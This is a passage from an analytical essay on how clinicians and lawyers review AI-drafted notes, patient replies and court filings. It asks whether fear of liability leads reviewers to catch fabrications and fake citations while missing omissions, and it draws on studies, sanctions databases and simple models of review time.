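Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at another Californian hospital system. They sorted 713 edited passages by subject, and a passage could count under more than one. Orders for tests and procedures appeared in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%.

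A doctor afraid of a lawsuit would check these subjects, but so would a doctor who cared only about patients. Changes to how certain a statement sounded would be a better sign of legal caution, and they appeared in only 4.1% of passages. For example, clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease". Even these edits may simply have made the notes more accurate. The low figure also doesn't prove that doctors felt no legal pressure, since many drafts may have contained nothing that needed softening.

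The edits also show clinicians filling gaps. They replaced words 855 times, inserted them 556 times and deleted them 393 times. Neurologists added how symptoms had developed over time, and a hand surgeon's note gained measurements for individual fingers. Specialists know what a note in their field normally contains, which probably makes a missing standard item easier to notice than a missing follow-up plan specific to one patient.

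The study cannot show how many errors the clinicians missed, because Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, did not count the mistakes that remained, and had no recordings to compare the notes with. They also did not ask the clinicians to explain each change.

In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in July and August 2024, and the vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of them. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits. Many of the unedited notes may have needed no correction, since the physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed.

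One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%, a difference that is harder to explain by the quality of the drafts. Some of it is surely style, and some may reflect trust in the tool. Most physicians interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* described checking the note as their professional responsibility, but others admitted they probably trusted the tool too much. One assumed it was accurate even for conversations in languages the physician did not speak.

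### Which errors survive review

An experiment in a Seoul emergency department at first seems to fit the prediction. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first without AI and then by editing AI drafts. The 50 drafts contained six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the fabrication, but the least experienced left it in.

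One fabrication is very little evidence. The physicians were also working on old cases in a simulated record system, where no patient could sue over what they wrote, so the five who corrected the fabrication did so without any legal threat. Song and colleagues looked for the omitted items in the notes written without AI but not in the edited drafts, so the number the physicians restored is unknown.

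Three other emergency physicians rated the notes on a five-point scale. Completeness averaged 4.34 for the raw drafts, 4.23 after editing and 4.03 for notes written without AI. Conciseness rose from 3.98 to 4.23 with editing. The physicians who edited the drafts spent a median of 32 seconds on each one and, judging by the ratings, cut more than they added.

Older evidence on dictation shows that human review can remove most serious errors. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes dictated in 2016 using speech recognition. Before review, 63.6% of them contained clinically significant errors. Professional transcriptionists reduced that share to 14.7%, and the doctors who then reviewed the notes reduced it to 7.8%. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review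 of medical voice technology, credits human review with the overall reduction.

In Zhou and colleagues' counts, doctors were no worse at restoring missing words than at removing added ones. Before signing, they fixed 24% of the 174 places where transcriptionists had left words missing and 18% of the places with added words. They did best with the remaining errors, mostly wrong words that looked out of place, and fixed 39% of them.

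An omission in a dictated note can be as hard to spot as one in an AI-drafted note. In one case, dictation software reduced a list of four allergies, three of them to drugs, to "Yellow dye". But dropped words often leave a broken sentence, whereas a language model can omit a whole topic and still write fluent prose.

The most direct test is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

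The results by type of error count against the prediction. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The exercise used only four faulty drafts, so a different choice of errors could have produced a different result. It also carried no legal risk, so it doesn't show whether fear of legal risk would make physicians focus on one kind of error.

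Clinicians may do somewhat better when finding omissions is part of the task. In a preliminary experiment reported in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed medical summaries and found 50.4% of the omissions without help. With software that flagged possible errors, the figure rose to 79.0%. The increase overstates the improvement in the clinicians' own work because the 79.0% includes every omission the software flagged, even when the clinician ignored the flag.

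The predicted imbalance is much clearer in software than in people. Fox and colleagues tested AI "judges", models that compare a note with the consultation transcript and look for problems. They gave eight versions of such a judge a sound note and a copy with one error, and recorded how often the flawed copy scored lower, counting ties as half. The rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for omissions, where 50% is no better than guessing. These judges face no legal liability, so a reviewer can miss omissions without fearing a lawsuit. Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check.

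### How much harm omissions do

Even if clinicians miss omissions and fabrications equally often, omissions could do more harm because drafts contain more of them. The largest set of severity ratings comes from Asgari and colleagues, who had 50 doctors examine 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were fabricated. The doctors judged 44% of the fabrications but only 16.7% of the omissions to be major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

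The omission rate is measured per sentence of the consultation, and the fabrication rate per sentence of the note, which usually has fewer sentences. For a hypothetical 150-sentence consultation and 40-sentence note, these rates would give about 5.2 omissions, 0.9 of them major, and 0.6 fabrications, 0.26 of them major. Major omissions would outnumber major fabrications by about three to one, although each fabrication is more likely to be major. The ratio would fall if the note were longer.

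The balance was different in Taylor and colleagues' pilot, where physicians reported omissions in 64 of the 356 drafts and fabrications in 41, but rated seven of the omissions and nine of the fabrications as serious. Judged by the number of serious errors, the two kinds were about equally dangerous. However, the physicians were assessing notes of their own consultations, so they could not report an omission if they had forgotten the same thing. The rating scale also covered risks to the physician and the health system, not just the patient, so a physician may have given an invented statement a high score partly because it was legally embarrassing.

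The difference affects how much liability-driven review could harm patients. In the example of 10,000 drafts, omissions were assumed to do three times as much total harm as fabrications, and the reviewer who only minimised claims left more than twice as much harm as necessary. If the two kinds of error did equal harm and led to the same claims as before, she would still leave about 50% more harm than necessary.

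Many omissions are trivial. In Song and colleagues' study, physicians writing without AI left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes, which suggests that physicians often considered those items unimportant. A 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues found omissions in 25 of 100 AI-written summaries and fabrications in two, but only one summary posed a moderate risk of harm, according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

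Clinicians do not always agree on what counts as an omission. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed suspected omissions in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. Still, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both confirmed.

Omitting an item can be harmful even if doctors often do it. O'Kane and colleagues cite nursing research in which half of the problems patients mentioned were never recorded, and busy people can omit useful information as easily as useless information. The other fifteen notes that the Seoul physicians wrote without AI included the missing items, so some physicians thought them worth writing down.

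A few omissions are plainly dangerous. Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot gave the highest severity rating to a note that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed, much like the missing X-ray in the opening example. Another serious omission was a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. Each of these could badly injure one identifiable patient, who might then sue, so they are not diffuse failures in the strict sense, and even a reviewer who fears only lawsuits has reason to look for them.

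*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out patients' stresses and social circumstances, normal findings, and reported symptoms. A patient could hardly sue because a note did not mention that he was caring for a sick wife, but that detail might help the next doctor understand why he keeps missing appointments. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often shortened or removed such details themselves, perhaps to keep notes readable. Longer notes can also make important information harder to find, so restoring every omission would not necessarily help patients.

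Doctors also have a good reason, unrelated to the law, to watch for fabrications. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in direct comparisons, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to invent it. Doctors who used to write their own notes are used to gaps in the record, but notes describing examinations that never happened are a newer problem. The next person to read such a note has little reason to suspect it.

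None of these studies followed patients to see whether uncorrected errors injured them. The severity ratings are judgements about what could happen, and they work better for a wrong drug dose than for a hundred notes that are each slightly less useful. The fourth premise, that the failures left unchecked do substantial harm, is well supported for a minority of omissions but is still mostly a guess for diffuse failures.

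### Replies to patients

Some of these subtler losses are easier to see in messages, because researchers can compare an AI draft with a doctor's own reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the AI drafts risked severe harm or death if a doctor sent them unchanged. The drafts explained more than the doctors' own replies but gave less direct advice. When doctors used AI, their replies became more alike.

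A larger study at Dartmouth found a similar weakness when it used 146,000 real conversations between patients and their doctors to compare AI drafts with what physicians would write. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts were often too long and skipped follow-up questions. A reply about stomach pain can be correct and polite and seem complete without asking when the pain began. If the answer would have changed the advice, the patient may never learn that the doctor should have asked.

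Doctors often discard weak drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 physicians at a Dutch hospital in 2024. The physicians started from the AI draft in 58% of cases, but only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful part of its wording. Those replies took about as long as replies written from scratch, with medians of 153 and 157 seconds. A physician who discards a vague draft and asks the missing question has corrected a diffuse failure, but a count of errors will not include it.

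## What lawyers are made to check in AI-drafted court filings

Unlike the clinicians who edited AI drafts in experiments, lawyers who file AI drafts in court face penalties for the errors they miss, and judges describe those errors in public rulings. Lawyers most often get into trouble for citing cases that do not exist, an error that is unusually easy to prove. If the threat of punishment leads reviewers to focus on provable errors in any field, it should do so in law.

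### From one airline case to 2,334

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over an injury on a flight. The airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case, arguing that the passenger had sued too late. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, his lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues point out in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) that he punished them less for using ChatGPT than for vouching for the cases after the court challenged them.

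Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions like this one. With a few exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI invented. Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified 690 cases by mid-December 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), 1,545 by early June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). This growth probably explains why Williams, in his study of New York's AI rules, gives the total as both "more than 1,500" and 2,293.

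New cases have become less frequent. Charlotin's database lists 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth as of late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools. It may be smaller than it looks, because he keeps finding older cases. The database grew by 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and late November 2026, but the four quarterly figures total only 1,390, so about 250 of the new entries date from 2025 or earlier.

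Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Williams cites a study in which software flagged AI-written text in about 18% of a sample of federal civil complaints in 2026, up from roughly 1% in 2023. Such detectors are often wrong, but if the true share is even half that, courts have caught fabrications in only a tiny share of AI-assisted filings.

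### What a signature certifies

New York's rule on AI in court papers, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. The New York State Unified Court System (2026) announced that lawyers must review AI-assisted papers carefully and make sure they contain nothing fabricated. But the order, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (New York State Unified Court System, 2026), puts that requirement in a model rule that each judge can adopt or ignore. The part that applies everywhere permits AI, opposes making lawyers disclose it, and leaves their existing duties in place. Under those duties, a signature already certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, the signer believes the paper contains no false material facts or frivolous legal arguments.

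Where a judge adopts the model rule, the signer must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, review the filing carefully, and check independently that none of its cases, statutes or other material is made up. The signature certifies both that the review took place and that the filing contains nothing fabricated, and the judge may impose a sanction if either is untrue. A judge can look up a suspicious case in a minute but has almost no way of telling how carefully someone read a brief. A lawyer who looked up every citation but never considered whether the argument was right would therefore be unlikely to be sanctioned under this rule.

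Judges can also write their own rules, and *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026) describes several. One Brooklyn judge makes lawyers certify that they have verified AI-generated arguments as well as authorities. Another requires lawyers to alert the court to fabrications in the other side's papers. Lebovits, a New York judge, has added no AI rule because he thinks the existing duties are enough.

The American Bar Association (ABA) took a broader approach in Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 ethics guidance on generative AI, which interprets model rules of conduct that states adopt in their own versions. The ABA tells lawyers not to rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", according to LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI, ABA Says Lawyers Must Have* (2024). The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer who does too little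 could breach her duty of competence. The guidance mentions citations to nonexistent court opinions as a known problem, according to a guide by Vaquill AI, a legal software company, but the duty to verify covers the whole draft.

Williams notes that Opinion 512 allows less checking when earlier tests of a tool give the lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on it. But according to a commentary in the National Law Review, developers change these tools constantly, so last week's experience may not predict today's reliability. A tool's good record on one task, such as summarising short contracts, is also little evidence of how well it does another, such as finding the right precedents.

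The table compares these duties with two older ones that also apply to AI-assisted filings.

| Rule | Errors it names | General duty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Arguments without a basis in law | Reasonable inquiry |
| New York's signature rule | False material facts, frivolous arguments | Reasonable inquiry |
| Part 161's model rule, if a judge adopts it | Fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes or other material | Careful review |
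| ABA Opinion 512 | None that limits the duty | An appropriate degree of verification |
| Duty of candour to the court | Statements the lawyer knows are false, adverse binding authority she knows about and withholds | None |

The duty of candour is the only duty that specifically covers omissions. If a lawyer knows of a binding decision directly against her client and the other side has not mentioned it, she must tell the court. But the duty covers only decisions she knows about, so she does not breach it by filing an AI draft without looking for others. Failing to look may be incompetent, but that is much harder to prove than a fake citation.

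Some courts are requiring lawyers to check for more than fabrication. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions another state's new requirement that lawyers verify that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer has to open the cases to do that, but she still doesn't have to look for cases the brief left out.

### When judges impose sanctions

Courts do not automatically sanction lawyers for fabricated citations. According to Restrepo and colleagues, judges have punished lawyers when the errors were numerous or serious, or when the lawyers gave evasive answers, but have sometimes let them off when nobody showed bad faith. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations, many of which he filed after the other side had exposed the first ones. The court fined him $5,000 for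 the fabrications and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal. Lebovits describes an August 2026 case in which a judge assumed that AI had made up one quotation in a brief and imposed no sanction.

The amounts are small compared with a malpractice award, but money is only part of the penalty. In July 2026, Connecticut's highest court sanctioned a lawyer for seven fake citations in two cases. He had to donate $1,000, take extra courses and post the decision online. Lebovits counted the lawyer's name 23 times in the decision. Doctors dread being sued even when an insurer pays, and a lawyer may similarly fear such a ruling far more than the fine.

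### What a reader cannot find on the page

Williams classifies fabricated cases, misquoted sources and misstated holdings (the legal points that cases decided) as errors of commission. A lawyer can check all of these against the published decisions. Free Law Project's free tool lets her look up a case by its citation, and developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. Finding out whether a real case supports the argument takes much more effort, because she has to read it carefully. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a misused case can pass both a standard citation check and a quick skim.

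Software does not yet close this gap. Williams describes a 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, who planted errors in legal briefs and asked AI models to find them. The models reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. The most sensitive system found 83% of the errors, but it flagged more sound citations than faulty ones. If a brief had 40 citations, six of them faulty, such a system might flag five of the faulty ones and eight sound ones. A lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would read 13 cases instead of 40, but she would miss one error, probably a wrong page reference or misrepresented content.

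The errors of omission Williams has in mind are missing facts and missing controlling authorities, which are decisions the court must follow. He says a lawyer can find these only by redoing the work, so he concludes that reviewing the output cannot fulfil the duty "even in principle".

Williams's example is "jurisdictional slippage", a term he takes from Lebovits. AI drafts may omit decisions of the Appellate Division, the appeals court whose rulings bind New York's trial judges, or apply a federal standard as if it were New York law. Federal courts often let a defendant win without trial by pointing out gaps in the plaintiff's evidence, while New York courts generally expect the defendant to produce evidence of his own. A brief could quote the federal rule accurately, cite only real cases and still lose the motion. Williams writes that Lebovits identified slippage as a major problem with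 AI-generated filings, but Lebovits lists it among several things to look for when reviewing AI-generated text and doesn't estimate how common it is.

Williams's claim that review cannot work even in principle is too strong. A lawyer who has argued such motions for twenty years will notice that the leading New York case is missing, just as specialist doctors notice when a note lacks something standard in their field. A less experienced lawyer can search the Appellate Division's decisions on the one question that matters, which takes far less time than researching the whole brief again. But both checks require knowledge that is not in the draft. Lawyers in an unfamiliar area are the least likely to notice what the AI missed, even though they have the most reason to use it for research.

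### Procedures in place of error rates

How much extra research is worth doing depends on how often the tool misses something important. Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to repeat the research behind a brief. If the tool misses a controlling case in one brief out of ten, she will find one missed case for every 30 hours of work. If it does so in one brief out of 200, finding one will take 600 hours, and her clients would probably prefer that she spend that time on something else.

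Williams argues that nobody has the figures for such a decision. He examined the rules, reports, ethics guidance and training materials that govern AI in New York's courts. These documents repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests, but the state bar association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. In his view, the institutions have relied on procedures such as training, checklists, approved tools and human review instead. One report directs legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates, although they are among the least able to do so.

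Lawyers may also skip the checks a procedure requires. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case that Williams cites, a law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently. One of its lawyers filed documents with fabrications anyway, and the court ordered training. Williams criticizes the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and the task required. That criticism is fair for omissions but odd for fake citations, because looking up every case in a brief takes so little effort that no lawyer needs an error rate to decide whether to do it.

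In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading AI legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The tools have changed since then, and the study tested answers to research questions rather than finished briefs. As Williams explains, lawyers have better evidence about software that sorts documents for disclosure to the other side. People can label a sample and count how many relevant documents the software missed. A brief is harder to score because lawyers often disagree about which cases it should have cited.

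Courts had to respond to AI before anyone had reliable error rates, so a general duty of careful review was the obvious thing to write, and it need not reflect a concern with liability. But a duty this vague leaves room for liability-driven review. When nobody can say how much checking is enough, a lawyer can best protect herself by preventing the one failure that would prove she did too little, which is citing a case that does not exist.

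### Do lawyers neglect everything else?

None of this shows that lawyers neglect the rest of the draft. Charlotin's database records invented and misrepresented material that courts noticed, so by design it excludes briefs whose only fault was a missing precedent. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often lawyers catch such omissions.

Judges also punish lawyers for errors other than invented cases. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type of hallucination up to December 2025, but false quotations and misrepresented precedents were also frequent. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. A federal judge removed a lawyer from an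 insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs over fictitious and inaccurate citations and holdings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The threat of sanctions therefore gives lawyers some reason to read the cases they cite, not just to confirm that they exist.

One Delaware lawyer behaved much as critics of liability-driven review would predict. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in which the defendants complained that a brief contained made-up quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with AI without verifying its citations, and he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had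 adopted a policy on AI and given training to over 200 of its staff. He had to pay a $2,500 sanction himself.

The lawyer dealt with the most obvious offence but not the more important one, perhaps because he was rushing to limit the damage. This is only one case, so it is weak evidence about the profession. It also shows a difference between the legal system and a clinic. The defendants had a financial interest in finding mistakes, and they read the corrected brief and objected again, but no one has a comparable financial interest in finding the mistakes in a patient's notes.

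Opposing lawyers don't always catch even fabricated citations. Courts have admonished lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in the other side's papers, and in at least two cases judges refused them legal fees or other relief, according to an ABA Journal report quoted by Currier (2026). This pressure makes it more likely that someone will catch a fake case, but it also gives lawyers on both sides a reason to spend time looking for the same kind of error.

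Whether an omission from a brief is caught depends largely on whom the missing material would have helped. If the brief leaves out a precedent that favours the other side, the opposing lawyer will gladly supply it. He has no wish to mention one that favours the client of the lawyer who filed the brief, though the duty of candour obliges him to if he knows of the decision and it is binding and directly against his own client. He has no duty to point out a good argument that the brief never makes.

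Hicks describes a test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Hicks gives no rates, so these mistakes could be rare. But an opponent benefits from keeping quiet about them, and a judge who sees a weak argument has no particular reason to suspect that the client had a better one.

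In theory, the client can sue for malpractice. Restrepo and colleagues say a dismissed case, a lost claim or extra legal costs could count as harm. But he would first have to discover the missing argument, probably by paying another lawyer to look, and then show that it would have changed the result. Clients with large claims may manage this. A tenant will probably blame the judge if she loses a $3,000 deposit because her lawyer's draft left out her best argument.

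### Where the checking time goes

The threat of sanctions for fake citations may divert very little of lawyers' attention. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and a lawyer has four hours to review it. If looking up each case takes a minute, she can spend half an hour confirming that they all exist and the other three and a half hours on the argument. Software that checks the whole list at once would save her most of that half hour. On these numbers, the fear of filing a fake case can hardly explain why she misses a controlling authority.

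Sanctions for misstated holdings could make lawyers spend far more time checking their briefs. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to read the relevant part of each case, checking 30 cases takes five hours, more than she has. She could then file a brief that describes every case correctly but overlooks the decision that matters most. The more kinds of visible error courts punish, the less time she may have to look for errors that don't show in the brief. But judges discuss earlier decisions in their opinions, so a lawyer who reads the cases properly may well come across the missing one, which she wouldn't find by only looking up citations.

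These times are invented because the studies Williams reviews do not measure how lawyers divide their checking time. They cover made-up answers from general chatbots, mistakes by commercial research tools, professors' preferences between AI and human answers, and software that verifies citations. None of them measures how often filings omit a controlling authority or a lawyer restores one before signing.

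Under Part 161, each New York judge decides whether to adopt the model rule, so researchers could test whether fear of sanctions crowds out other checking. They could compare similar motions from before and after a judge adopts the rule, using motions heard by other judges as a control. If fear of sanctions does crowd out other checking, fabrications should fall and missed Appellate Division decisions should rise. If both fell, the rule would have made lawyers more careful in general.

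## Whether liability causes the misses

Reviewers who faced no liability would still miss some errors in AI drafts, perhaps the same ones. A lawyer who overlooks a missing precedent may have spent her time checking citations that could get her fined. She may also have been tired or rushed, or may never have heard of the precedent. Changing the law will change what reviewers check only if fear of liability causes at least part of the neglect.

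The same misses could have other causes. Omissions may be harder to see than invented facts. Reviewers may trust the machine too much, or lack the time to check properly. They may also never hear about the errors they missed, and so never learn to look for them. These explanations imply different outcomes if legal exposure rises and nothing else changes.

| Explanation | Effect of more legal exposure | What should reduce the misses |
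|---|---|---|
| Fear of liability | More litigable errors caught, fewer diffuse failures | Making diffuse failures count for the reviewer |
| Omissions are hard to see | Little change | A list of things to look for |
| Automation bias | Little change | An independent opinion before seeing the draft |
| Too little time | Little change | More minutes per draft |
| No feedback | Little change | Audits that tell reviewers what they missed |

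### Omissions are harder to see

AI review tools can miss omissions even though they face no liability. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper.

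Fox and colleagues, whose AI judges did little better than chance on omissions, improved detection by having a model first list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two methods still flagged only about 37% of the notes with an omission. The consequences of a mistake had not changed, so the improvement fits the idea that omissions are hard to see.

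The evidence from people is weaker. In the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. They know what a good reply contains, so they may have had something to look for that the software did not.

Researchers could test the two explanations by looking at errors that are easy to see but rarely lead to claims, such as an obviously vague note or an antibiotic prescribed for a cold. Reviewers would correct these errors if visibility determines what they catch, but would leave many of them alone if fear of lawsuits determines what they check.

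### Trust in the machine

Experiments showed automation bias long before AI drafts became a concern. In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students monitor gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation. Half had an automated aid that announced events but failed to announce six out of 100. The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while the students without it missed 0.18.

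The students took part for course credit, and nobody could sue them. They did not think the aid was perfect, and guessed that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They also followed about four of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

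Sánchez describes similar results in medicine. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

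A smaller study bears more directly on omissions. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers apparently took the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find.

Training may not solve the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked on six cases with a chatbot. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

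Sánchez notes that the mammogram suggestions came from a simulated system with a far higher error rate than real products have, and that the study of missed cancers used a deliberately difficult set of cases. These experiments show that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias, but not how many errors it causes in practice. This bias may not be specific to machines. In another experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

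Automation bias is a better explanation of why reviewers miss errors than of which errors they miss. A doctor who trusts the draft too much will probably overlook the invented lung examination as well as the missing X-ray. The case against liability-driven review predicts that doctors will overlook one more often than the other, but none of these experiments compared errors that people could sue over with errors they could not.

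Automation bias is also hard to diagnose from a single mistake. It is the only psychological bias named in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of it. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is hard to prove, partly because there is often no way to establish what the unbiased decision would have been. They also point out that the bias has technical, psychological and social causes that interact, and the chance to share the blame with a manufacturer could be one of them.

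### Too many drafts and no news of the misses

An institution can lose control of its errors simply because it has too much to check. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, develops this argument from an earlier preprint, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026). Let *V* be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* the time that a proper review of each one takes, and *C* the reviewers' total time. Proper review is possible only if

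*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

If reviewers have too little time for the work, they must skip some outputs or skim them all, which makes them less likely to catch an error. If a share *p* of *V* outputs contain an error and reviewers detect a share *d* of those errors, the institution sees *Vpd* errors and misses the other *Vp*(1 − *d*).

Suppose a benefits office produces 1,000 AI-drafted decisions a month. Each needs three minutes of review, and the staff have exactly the 50 hours this takes. One draft in ten contains an error and the staff catch 60% of them, so each month they record 60 errors and miss 40. The next year, the office produces 2,000 drafts a month with the same staff and the same error rate. Each draft now gets half the time, and detection falls to 30%. The staff still record 60 errors a month, but they miss 140. A manager who looks only at the number of recorded errors would see no change.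 If detection fell to 20%, the staff would record 40 errors, and the manager might conclude that the software had improved.

Evidence from patent offices supports the link between time and quality. Naito cites research by Melissa Wasserman and Michael Frakes, one of the economists who studied military hospitals. Examiners searched less and granted more and weaker patents after promotions that reduced their time per application. Examiners don't pay damages when a court strikes down a patent, so time pressure can make review more lenient even when reviewers don't fear liability.

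Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work keeps growing by a constant percentage each year. At 30% a year, doubling the staff delays the overload by about 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Naito applies the argument mainly to courts, patent offices and scientific journals, where outsiders can submit as much as they like. A hospital with a fixed staff can control its caseload more easily. His inequality is still a hypothesis, and nobody has yet fitted it to real data.

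More accurate AI reduces *p*, but it may reduce *d* as well, because people are more likely to miss rare errors. It may also weaken the incentive to look, the problem Bastani and Cachon identified. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, some organisations may prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

Reviewers also get no feedback on the errors they don't see. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

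A lawsuit is one of the few ways a reviewer can learn of an error she missed, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers focus on certain errors because they fear liability or because those are the errors they hear about. Lawyers hear constantly about invented citations because courts publish rulings on them, but seldom hear about a good argument that a brief left out. Even if judges abolished the fines, lawyers might still check citations first because they think fake cases are the main way AI goes wrong.

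### Different causes, the same misses

A model of checking shows how little a count of missed errors can reveal about their cause. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows it from the mathematics of searching for lost objects. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, a reviewer who checks for *t* minutes finds it with probability 1 − exp(−*t*/κ). Let *q* be the chance, as she sees it, that the draft contains an error, *c* the cost of missing the error and *R* the cost of fixing it, both in minutes of work. She minimises the expected cost by checking for

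*t* = κ ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/κ)

minutes, or not at all if this is negative.

Lijo counts the loss from a missed error no matter who bears it. If a reviewer thought only of lawsuits, *c* would include only the part of that loss she expected to bear herself, which is small for a diffuse failure. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

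| What changes | Minutes of checking | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9 | 83% |
| A missed error costs her a third as much | 3.2 | 47% |
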